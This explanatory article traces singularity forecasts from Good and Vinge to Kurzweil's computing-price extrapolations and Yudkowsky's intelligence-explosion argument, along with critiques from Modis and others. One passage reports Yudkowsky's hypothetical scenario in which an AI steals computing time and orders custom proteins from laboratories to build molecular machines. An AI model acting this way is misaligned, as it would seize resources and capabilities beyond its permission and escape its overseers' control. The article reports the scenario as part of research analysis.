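# The technological singularity of Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, and the argument that it is impossible after 2050

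## What do people mean by the singularity?

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history caused by accelerating technology. In most versions, the cause is machines that improve themselves or design better machines than people can. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, bases his prediction on the steady improvement of computers and dates the singularity to 2045. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases his on a feedback loop in which intelligence improves intelligence, and he has little trust in steady curves as a guide to when the loop will start. A further claim, the 2050 claim, is that if no singularity has happened by about 2050, none can happen afterwards.

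### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function is undefined or no longer well-behaved. The function 1/x has no value at x = 0 and grows without limit as positive x approaches 0. Ulam (1958) applied the word to history in *John von Neumann*, a memorial article for the mathematician. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as people knew it could not go on. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence and did not make clear which of them chose the word. The sentence directly follows von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science, and the passage does not mention intelligent machines.

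In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought this would unquestionably lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument shows that the machine could build a better one, but not that each improvement would make the next one easy or quick enough to keep the chain going. Much of the later dispute is about whether it would.

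*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the idea its popular name. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good at length, including Good's estimate that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. Vinge himself wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four routes to it: computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, large networks might do so together with their users, people might work so closely with computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and he based his dates mostly on its steady progress.

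Vinge was much less confident about what would come afterwards. He argued that animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected the step from human to superhuman minds to be as radical, and called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Science-fiction writers had run into this difficulty first, because their most careful extrapolations now led, in the near future, to something they could not describe. The event horizon thesis is this claim that people cannot predict the future once minds smarter than theirs exist. It is named after the boundary around a black hole from inside which no light escapes. Vinge thought rapid progress without superhuman minds would amount only to "a glut of technical riches". He considered superhumanity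 the essence of the singularity, though later users of the word have often ignored this distinction.

Kurzweil popularized the term in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The book defines the singularity, in a passage quoted in MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011), as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. This definition does not include superhuman machines, which Vinge thought essential, but they play a large part in the rest of Kurzweil's account. Kurzweil also added the idea that humans would merge with their computers through nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces, as Kahn notes in *Welcome to the singularity* (2026). Shivam's *AI singularity explained* gives Kurzweil's dates as around 2029 for human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people can, and around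 2045 for the merger.

### Exponential growth and the S-curve

Kurzweil's case rests on exponential growth, which is growth with a constant doubling time. If a computer does one unit of work per second today and the speed of computers doubles every two years, a computer will do 32 units per second after ten years, 1,024 after twenty, and more than a million after forty. The speed grows quickly, but it is finite at every date.

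An S-curve looks the same at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Suppose no computer can do more than 1,000 units per second, and the growth rate shrinks in proportion as the room left below that limit shrinks.

| Year | Exponential growth | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 999 |

For the first ten years, an observer with ordinary measuring errors could not tell the two columns apart. Extrapolating any technology has the same problem, because the early part of the curve carries very little information about whether there is a ceiling or where it is.

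Kurzweil wrote, in the chapter that The Kurzweil Library reproduces, that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. A pure exponential has no such bend, and where the knee appears depends on the scale of the chart. A plot of the middle column up to year 20 seems to turn sharply upward near its right-hand edge, and so does a plot up to year 40. Kurzweil did say that growth rates would remain finite, and would look vertical only to people who had not enhanced their minds.

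Vinge had already considered a future in which progress stops before a singularity. Some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most of their colleagues believed. If they were right, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion) short of a human brain. In that case, he thought, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The world would have some very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence. Vinge wrote that this would look like a golden age and would also be the end of progress.

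### Three schools

By 2007 people were using "singularity" for several different ideas. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought in a September post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. For each, he separated a core claim from a strong claim that goes much further.

Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up because each generation of tools helps to make the next. On this view, people underestimate how much change is coming because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

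Yudkowsky classed Vinge's view as a separate school, the event horizon. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so a technology that improves on human intelligence will create a future different in kind, and stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because only a mind at least as smart could know what a superhuman mind would do. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it would move, you would have to play at its level. The example also shows the weakness of the strong claim, since a club player who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still say quite safely who will win. Vinge himself did not fully accept the strong claim. He predicted that progress after the singularity would be much faster, and he thought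 some guesses about the post-human world were better than others.

Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the intelligence explosion school. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that makes minds smarter creates a feedback loop. People with brain-computer interfaces, for example, would probably use their added intelligence to design better interfaces. The strong claim is that the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress would then move at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and would produce minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones before physical limits stopped it. Yudkowsky added that this progress need not be a smooth exponential.

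The core claims of the three schools are compatible. If technology speeds up its own development, smarter minds arrive sooner; once they exist, they speed it up further, and the world they make is likely to look strange to people alive now. The strong claims contradict each other, as Yudkowsky showed with a forecast for the year 2099. Suppose someone makes the forecast by extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Starting from 2007, that gives 46 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 70 trillion. Now suppose that AI passes the human level before 2099. On the strong event horizon claim, the forecast is worthless from that point, because the forecaster is trying to outguess minds smarter than his own. On the strong intelligence explosion claim, the forecast is much too slow, because doubling every two years was the pace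 of human engineers, who no longer do the engineering. The event horizon and intelligence explosion schools also conflict with each other, though less sharply, because predicting a rapid rise to superintelligence means predicting what happens after AI passes the human level, which the strong event horizon claim rules out.

Yudkowsky told Machine Intelligence Research Institute readers that he found it very annoying when people mashed together the different schools of thought about the singularity. Yet *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, also groups them by citing Kurzweil and Vinge side by side as examples of later authors who called Good's intelligence explosion "the Singularity".

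The singularity of Kurzweil and Yudkowsky is really two theories that share a premise, that technological progress speeds up further progress. Kurzweil thinks this has been happening for a very long time along a smooth curve. He treats human-level AI as one more point on that curve, so he can extrapolate a date for it. Yudkowsky thinks the feedback that matters begins only when technology improves the minds that do the designing. The change may then be abrupt, and earlier progress is little guide to when it will come, because unimproved human brains produced that progress. A decade in which chips stopped getting better would therefore invalidate Kurzweil's calculation, whereas it might delay Yudkowsky's feedback loop but would not weaken the argument for it.

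### Two other senses of the word

Mathematicians use the word more strictly. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defines a singularity as an infinite change of an observable quantity in a finite time, and quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky to show how one might arise. The argument assumes that computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research, and that AIs of human ability then take over. After two years the AIs' speed has doubled, so they do the next two years' worth of research in one year, the next in six months, and the one after that in three. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on add up to four years. At three years and nine months the AIs are sixteen times as fast as when they started, and their speed passes any given number before the four years are up. This is singular growth, whereas exponential growth never becomes infinite in a finite time.

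Hutter observes that, on this argument, Moore's law implies its own breakdown, through a huge acceleration rather than the slowdown most people expect. He also thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict sense, so he uses a separate term, intelligence explosion, for a rapid rise far beyond the human level that doesn't have to be infinite. Whether a real feedback loop would keep shortening its doubling time depends on conditions that the 1996 argument assumes.

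The last sense is nearly the opposite. The Extropians, a movement of technological optimists that flourished in the 1990s, once defined the singularity in their FAQ as the inflection point, the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. This is the middle of an S-curve, and in the table above it falls just before year 20, as the speed passes 500. Yudkowsky dismissed this definition because it picks out a moment without giving any reason to care about it. The definition is also impractical, because nobody could be sure the moment had come until the slowdown was already under way.

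Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their makers intend, have largely stopped using the word, according to AISafety.info. Technology executives took it up in 2026, in different senses. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quoted Vinge in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, but his evidence was that AI had begun to work at the frontier of science and would speed up science as a whole. When Sam Altman, the head of the rival company OpenAI, said in July that the world was now in the singularity, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the term as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, which is closer to Good's meaning. The founders of the payments company Stripe dated the singularity to January 1, and the company described the signs to Kahn as a surge in new businesses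 and in how fast they grew. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* includes a complaint from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that none of the chief executives making such claims had defined what they meant.

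## How does Kurzweil get from computing trends to 2045?

Kurzweil reaches 2045 by extending a curve of how much computing power a dollar buys, until the hardware people buy in a single year is a billion times as powerful as all human brains combined. He expects the curve to keep rising because of a theory he calls the law of accelerating returns.

### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) begins with the claim that an evolutionary process speeds up because each stage produces methods that the next stage uses. Kurzweil counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution because people use each generation of tools to build the next. Engineers, for instance, design new chips on computers that contain the previous generation of chips. He adds that as computing becomes cheaper and more useful, people spend more on improving it, which raises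 the growth rate itself.

The essay includes a small mathematical model. Let V stand for the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. With a and b as constants:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. Kurzweil then assumes that total spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially, so knowledge accumulates at the rate bNV. The percentage growth rate becomes abN, which rises every year. This is a double exponential, a form of super-exponential growth, which means growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. V is still finite at every date, so nothing in the model becomes infinite in 2045 or any other year.

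The model depends mostly on the assumption that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, as though chip designers with twice the computing learned twice as much per year. Kurzweil does not measure knowledge (W) separately, so the only evidence for the model is the curve he built it to fit.

That curve comes from 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century, which he ranked by calculations per second per $1,000. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but his line bent upward because the doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2001. The machines belong to five kinds of hardware, or paradigms: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, in which progress speeds up and then levels off. When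 engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further, for example, transistors took over. Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to follow.

The joined curve stays exponential only if new paradigms keep improving computing at about the same rate as earlier ones. Suppose each paradigm delivers a thousandfold improvement over twenty years, so that computing power doubles about every two years. If the next one takes forty years to deliver the same gain, the doubling time stretches to about four years, even though no paradigm has failed.

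### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil applies the same reasoning to technology as a whole. He holds that the overall rate of progress, which he gauges by how quickly one paradigm replaces another, doubles about every ten years. He concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

Kurzweil's 20,000-year figure follows if each decade's progress is calculated at the rate reached by the end of that decade. The first decade runs at double speed and yields 20 years of progress, the second yields 40, the third 80, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. The same method gives his claim that a century's worth of progress would take 25 calendar years, since 20, 40 and half of 80 add up to 100. If the rate rises smoothly instead of in steps, the century's total is about 14,800 years, so 20,000 is right only as an order of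 magnitude.

A "year of progress" is a much vaguer unit than a calculation per second. In *Reinventing humanity*, a later article, Kurzweil equated the whole twentieth century with about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He expected the world to make another 20 years' worth by 2014, and the same again in the seven years after that. If so, people lived through two twentieth centuries' worth of technical progress between 2000 and 2021. That is hard to believe, because nothing in those years compares with the arrival of cars, aircraft, antibiotics and computers together. US productivity growth also slowed. Productivity grew by 36 percent from 1990 to 2004 but by only 18 percent from 2005 to 2019, according to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay for the twentieth anniversary of Kurzweil's book. Productivity is an imperfect measure of invention, but a pace of progress that doubles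 every decade should have some visible effect on it.

### The 2045 calculation

The date depends only on computing, where Kurzweil's data are much better. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimates that 10¹⁶ computations per second would be enough to reproduce what a human brain does. Simulating every neuron in detail would take about a thousand times more. At 10¹⁶ each, ten billion human brains would have a combined capacity of 10²⁶ computations per second. He compares this total with the computing capacity that the world buys in a year.

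| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Computations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| World spending on computing per year | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Computations per second bought per year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | about equal | a billion times as much |

Each figure in the third row is 10⁹ times the one in the first, because $1 trillion is a billion times $1,000. Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045 because he thinks computing power a billion times greater than human brainpower would profoundly expand it. In the early 2030s, computing would only match human brainpower, which he does not count as a profound expansion.

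In the first row, the computing that $1,000 buys must grow a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. That is about thirty doublings in roughly thirteen years, or one every five months. At the yearly doubling that Kurzweil reported in 2001, the same growth would take thirty years and finish in the early 2060s. The 2045 date therefore depends on the growth rate continuing to rise, as it does in his double exponential.

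Kurzweil does not derive the billionfold threshold. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, rebuilt his argument step by step in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and found it unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not count as a profound transformation when those of the mid-2040s would. The choice of threshold hardly matters on Kurzweil's own curve, where a thousandfold change moves the date by only about four years. If computing improves tenfold per decade, the same change moves it by thirty years. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares one year's production of computers with the whole existing stock of brains, but considers this a minor gap because hardware lasts only a few years.

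### From hardware to intelligence

The calculation so far covers only how much hardware a trillion dollars would buy. Kurzweil accepts that hardware capacity is necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI. He argues that the software will also arrive in time, mainly because scientists will copy the design of the brain.

Kurzweil reports that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year. He also argues that the brain's design cannot be hopelessly complicated, because the compressed human genome is between 30 and 100 million bytes and only part of it describes the brain. A short stretch of genetic instructions lays down a wiring pattern that the cerebellum repeats billions of times. Researchers had already built working models of some regions. The neuroscientist Lloyd Watts had written software that imitated the brain's processing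 of sound well enough to pick out one speaker against background noise. A group in Texas had simulated the cerebellum and trained the simulation to link a tone with a puff of air to the eye, much as human volunteers do.

None of this gives a date. Scans could get sharper every year for decades before anyone understood how the cortex reasons. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed Kurzweil's view that such understanding grows exponentially. AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil never compares the speed of software and hardware progress, so it is unclear why both should be ready at the same time.

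The AI systems that came closest to Kurzweil's forecast, large language models, learn from vast amounts of text and owe little to brain scans. Kurzweil mentioned this route in 2001, when he predicted that computers would be able to read and understand documents by the 2010s, but he called reverse engineering the brain the most compelling route. The success of language models is therefore better evidence for his dates than for the reasoning behind them.

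Software can also improve faster than hardware, so a count of computations may understate progress. Kurzweil cites the mathematician Martin Grötschel's example of a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is only one type of problem, though, and mathematicians had worked on it intensively.

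The calculation also lacks a way to convert computing into intelligence. Kurzweil moves directly from a billion times the computations to intelligence a billion times more powerful. But a million copies of a competent engineer are not equivalent to one engineer a million times as clever, because they might get through a great deal of work and still be stuck on the same problems. To turn 10³⁵ computations per second into a statement about intelligence, Kurzweil would need programs that use the hardware for thinking, evidence that 10¹⁶ is enough for one mind, and an estimate of how much more a mind can do with more computing. In his book, he argues at length for the first, gives estimates for the second and says very little about the third.

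### Kurzweil's current view

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, the 2024 sequel, Kurzweil keeps the 2045 date but changes the size of the jump in computing power. He describes the singularity, a term he stresses is a metaphor, as people merging with AI through layers of virtual neurons in the cloud that connect to the brain. He now writes of millions of times the computing power that biology gave us, whereas the billionfold figure in the 2005 book compared a year's new hardware with all human brains. If everyone alive gained a millionfold, the total would be about 10³², a thousandth of the total implied by the 2005 book. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, the sequel avoids putting numbers on future computing.

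In a 2024 interview that the NZ Herald carried, Kurzweil cited the trend line for computing per dollar as the reason the singularity was only twenty years away. His later statements follow the same timetable. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) reported in *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* that Kurzweil told the HumanX conference in San Francisco in April 2026 to expect human-level AI by 2029 at the latest. He said that by the early 2030s people would find it hard to tell whether a thought came from their brain or from AI, and that later in the decade AI would enter the brain without surgery. He is writing a book, for publication in 2029, about the arrival of human-level AI. In September the Hungarian news site ma.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* that he still expected human-level AI by 2029, and a millionfold gain in intelligence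 by 2045. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes him in November describing AI as "a way of us expanding who we are", and he expects that expansion to be exponential.

### Where the price of computing stands

Hardware has improved more slowly than Kurzweil projected. He writes in *The Singularity Is Nearer* that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, which is a doubling every 16 months over some eighteen years. That is very fast, but slower than the yearly doubling of 2001, and the 2045 calculation required the doubling time to keep shrinking.

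In 2023, $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ computations per second. *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that, by Kurzweil's own data, it bought about a hundredth of that. A table in *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar result. Its best entry is Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, at 1.3 × 10¹⁴ computations per second for $1,000. This figure assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast but imprecise, and it halves with 16-bit arithmetic. Kurzweil has since added a newer Nvidia chip, which he puts at 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. The formula in his 2001 essay gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ for 2025, so the gap is still about a hundredfold. In a talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his recent statements, he instead compares the chip with a 1939 computer and gets a 75-quadrillion-fold improvement.

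Other ways of counting give slower growth. AI Impacts' *recent trend in the cost of computing*, which used data up to early 2017, found that computing per dollar doubled only every 3.7 years among the better machines. Kurzweil's chart takes the best machine of each period, and the latest ones are chips that specialize in the arithmetic AI needs. That is reasonable if the subject is AI, but part of the recent rise comes from changing what the machine calculates.

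If the 16-month doubling continues, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁹ computations per second by 2045. A trillion dollars would buy a hundred times the capacity of all human brains, where Kurzweil expected a billion times. *Halfway to the Singularity* treats 10¹⁹ as the most that 2045 might bring, and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ as much more likely. Even with 16-month doubling, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ until the mid-2070s. Kurzweil's earlier milestone, when a trillion dollars buys the capacity of all human brains, would come in about 2036, only a few years late. The blog post *the singularity* roughly estimates that all existing computers together equal 30 million H100s, or about 6 × 10²² computations per second, which is less than a thousandth of Kurzweil's figure for all human brains.

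The shortfall weakens his 2045 date more than his date for human-level AI. A company that spends billions of dollars on chips can buy many times one brain's worth of computing, regardless of how much $1,000 buys. But the 2045 date depends on how many such minds people could afford to run, and the price per computation matters more for that.

### Modis and the S-curve

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks the whole approach is wrong. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that natural growth that starts out exponential always bends into an S-curve, as a rabbit population in a fenced field does when the grass runs short.

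Modis then estimates how much growth is left. An exponential runs 15 percent above the matching S-curve when the S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, and he takes this as the latest point at which anyone could confuse the two. If Kurzweil's "knee" lies there, the ceiling is only about seven times higher. For a lower limit on that percentage, he uses historical cases. US oil production began to matter greatly to society in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced horses. It had then reached 7 percent of its eventual total, which leaves a factor of 14. World population gives a similar answer. Modis concludes that any trend now having a serious effect on society has about one order of magnitude left, which is far too little for a singularity.

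This works only if the ceiling is already known. Modis can say that oil was at 7 percent of its ceiling in the 1930s because he has the later data. For computing, he infers a ceiling from Kurzweil's remark that the trend was nearing its knee, although he accepts that an exponential has no knee. Computing per dollar has risen about 11,200-fold since Kurzweil's book came out, while Modis's maximum was 14-fold. Some of that gain comes from less precise arithmetic, but far too little to account for the difference. Modis also wrote that the boom in internet use was over for the time being, and expected use outside the United States and the European Union to reach a ceiling of 33 percent within ten years. In 2024, Kurzweil wrote that social media and smartphones connected most of the world's population.

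In his reply to Modis, which appeared with the chapter, Kurzweil complains that Modis borrowed the point about S-curves from him. He says that individual paradigms level off, but a new one takes over as the old one nears its limits, and that this had already happened at least four times in computing. He says his law does not cover population, GDP or nuclear power, because they are not information technologies, or the number of internet users, because there are only so many people. He argues that the right measure is calculations per second per dollar, and he puts the physical limits on that trillions of times higher than the level at the time.

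Modis had anticipated part of this answer. He argues that a chain of S-curves usually fits inside a larger S-curve that also levels off. Italy built its railways in three waves, and chemists discovered the stable elements in four, but both processes came to an end. Kurzweil is too quick to call this point irrelevant. Four successful replacements are good evidence that engineers can replace a worn-out technology, but weaker evidence that the next replacement will come on time and bring as much improvement. The 2045 calculation needs both. Physical limits leave room for improvement, but that doesn't guarantee that anybody will find a way to use it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements of this kind are mostly about the history of technology, and that technical knowledge of AI cannot settle them. That seems right about the long run, though the shortfall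 since 2005 can be measured.

In a comment printed beside Kurzweil's reply, Vinge thought the critical questions were how much computing and software superhuman intelligence requires and whether progress will get that far. An S-curve with a high enough ceiling would reach that level. So even if Modis is right that every trend levels off, the singularity could still happen.

### The milestone charts

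Near the beginning of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil charts major turning points in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet, and shows the gaps between them shrinking towards the present. The data came from Modis, who had collected 302 milestones from the timelines of various scholars and grouped them into 28 clusters. Modis acknowledges that two of his fifteen timelines had arrived without dates or consisted of his own guesses, and that another came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. He also had to assume that all 28 milestones were equally important. Under that assumption, the amount of change each milestone brings is the inverse of the wait until the next, so a chart of accelerating change shows only that the gaps are shrinking.

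Modis fitted two curves to these data. If change per milestone grew exponentially, the next milestones would fall in 2009, 2015, 2018 and 2020, and by 2022 they would come every six days, with infinite change less than a year later. If change per milestone followed an S-curve, the next two would fall in 2033 and 2078. Both curves fit the past about equally well.

The first forecast shows that Kurzweil's two main charts describe different kinds of growth. Computing per dollar rises quickly but is finite at every date. The milestones, like the doublings in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, come at ever shorter intervals that add up to a finite time. This makes their growth singular, and the date of that singularity has already passed. Modis notes a problem with the S-curve too: by symmetry, it would put the end of the universe about 15 billion years from now, and 28 points are weak evidence for such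 a large claim.

He also offers a simpler explanation, which counts against both curves. People remember recent events better and overrate them, so a list of important events will always cluster near the date it was written. When an acquaintance told him that Facebook belonged on the list beside the internet, he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. In 2012 he could see no candidate for the next milestone. Someone updating the list today would probably add the AI systems of the 2020s, roughly midway between one curve's 2009 and the other's 2033.

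## How does self-improvement become an explosion in Yudkowsky's account?

Yudkowsky argues that technology comes from intelligence, and that engineers might use that technology to build an AI that is better than they are at designing AI. If that AI then designs a still better one, the process becomes a loop in which each AI designs the next. This argument does not depend on the price of computing.

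Engineers already use computers to design better computers, but Yudkowsky thinks this loop lacks an essential step, which is improving the engineers' own brains. A faster computer gives them results sooner but does not make them think faster. Writing, science and computers all helped people make further discoveries, while human brains stayed much the same as they were ten thousand years ago. An AI is a program running on chips, and a capable enough AI could improve both the program and the chips.

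This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, which means that AI repeatedly does some or all of the work of making better AI. Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) gives Anthropic's narrower definition, an "AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, points out there that somebody has to decide what counts as "better". If each AI refines the definition for the next, its descendants could be very different after a few generations. Zittrain thinks this also shows how hard the process is to start.

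### The chain reaction

A closed loop of self-improvement can still die out. It explodes only if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one similar improvement, as Yudkowsky wrote in his 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called this average k, a symbol borrowed from reactor physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms.

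Suppose researchers start the loop with 100 improvements. The table gives the number of new improvements in later rounds for three values of k.

| Round | k = 0.9 | k = 1.0 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 35 | 100 | 259 |
| 20 | 12 | 100 | 673 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 100 | 11,739 |
| Total by round 50 | 995 | 5,100 | 128,130 |

At 0.9 the loop is still useful. The original 100 improvements lead to about 900 more before the process dies out, and if people supply 100 new ones every round, output settles at 1,000 per round. But output soon dwindles to nothing once people stop supplying improvements, whereas at 1.1 it keeps growing without them.

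The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago, went through both conditions on December 2, 1942. The team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time, and after each step the radiation rose and then leveled off. Fermi then had the rod drawn out another twelve inches, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. With a k of only 1.0006, the radiation had doubled 14 times, growing by a factor of about 16,000.

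The growth was slow enough to control because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were released late, as fission products decayed. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. The value of k determines whether a loop sustains itself, but how fast it grows also depends on the generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. For an AI, a change to its own code is like a prompt neutron, and an improvement that requires a new chip factory is like a late one.

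Yudkowsky uses the pile to explain the condition for an explosion, and says he does not intend it as evidence that AI would meet it. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so an AI's k could start above 1 and fall below it. But an AI might look for ways around whatever was slowing it down, whereas uranium cannot push a control rod back out. He therefore thinks the problem is closer to economics than to physics.

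He gives no value of k for AI. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the present self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If strength means k, then k is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and 100 improvements by people lead to only 11 to 25 more. Naam admits that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

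### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Whether k exceeds 1 depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, Yudkowsky's term for how much an AI gains each time it uses its thinking to obtain more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms. Each of these gives it more or better thinking to use in the next round. He quotes a similar condition from the philosopher David Chalmers, that within a certain class of systems, an increase in intelligence must produce an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that those systems can design.

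The returns on self-improvement could be very poor. If ability rises only with the logarithm of the work an AI does on itself, a million units of work give log₁₀(1,000,000) = 6 units of ability. Adding those 6 units to its effort raises its ability only to log₁₀(1,000,006), or about 6.000003, and further rounds change almost nothing. Yudkowsky calls this an intelligence fizzle. Engineers in such a world might build an AI as able as John von Neumann, but millions of copies would accomplish little more than one, and it would be cheaper to employ people.

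With k just above 1, he expects an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown in roughly this way for decades, as people reinvest what they produce. AIs would take over people's thinking work little by little, and growth would gradually speed up. It could still become very fast. The economist Robin Hanson has predicted that the world economy would come to double in somewhere between a month and a year.

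The intelligence explosion itself requires a k well above 1 and short rounds. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on other people's computers, until it is clever enough to predict the structures of proteins. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the products to build molecular machines and then faster processors. In 2020, researchers at Google DeepMind largely solved protein structure prediction with AlphaFold, a specialized program that had not first improved itself as the AI in the scenario does.

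His main evidence against a fizzle comes from human evolution. Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors without becoming any better at doing so. If each gain in intelligence had required exponentially more effort, the later steps would have taken far longer than the earlier ones. Yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" but reaches about the same conclusion after a longer analysis.

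Those ancestors' brains also grew, but in *New report*, his introduction to the 2013 work, Yudkowsky rejects using that growth to calculate how much intelligence a given amount of extra brain provides. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection should stop enlarging a brain once the benefit of more tissue no longer justifies the energy. Continued growth suggests that extra tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because evolution had found better ways to wire it. If so, better design made additional hardware more useful, and the same might happen in AI.

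This evidence is relevant but indirect. Evolution works by trial and error, so a step that was easy for evolution may be hard for an engineer, or the other way round. There is also a selection effect, because only a species whose evolution went well enough to produce scientists can ask how difficult it was. Yudkowsky discusses both problems, but even if he can answer them, the fossils show only the steps up to human intelligence, and the ones above it may be harder.

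Yudkowsky bases the rest of his case on human research. The gains from farming, science and computing have compounded for centuries, although nobody could use them to build a larger brain or faster neurons. An AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself, so he expects its growth to be much steeper. This follows if the problems stay equally hard, but if each discovery makes the next one harder, an AI might need much of its extra intelligence just to keep up the old pace.

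Yudkowsky hopes only for rough answers about an intelligence explosion, such as whether the loop of self-improvement can sustain itself at all. Fermi could calculate that his pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks because he understood neutrons and uranium. Nobody understands thinking that well, or knows how hard it would be to improve a general AI by adding resources or changing its algorithms. Yudkowsky proposes that each side write its assumptions about returns as equations, so that historical evidence can rule some of them out. He thinks people probably cannot know when an explosion will occur.

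### The debate with Hanson

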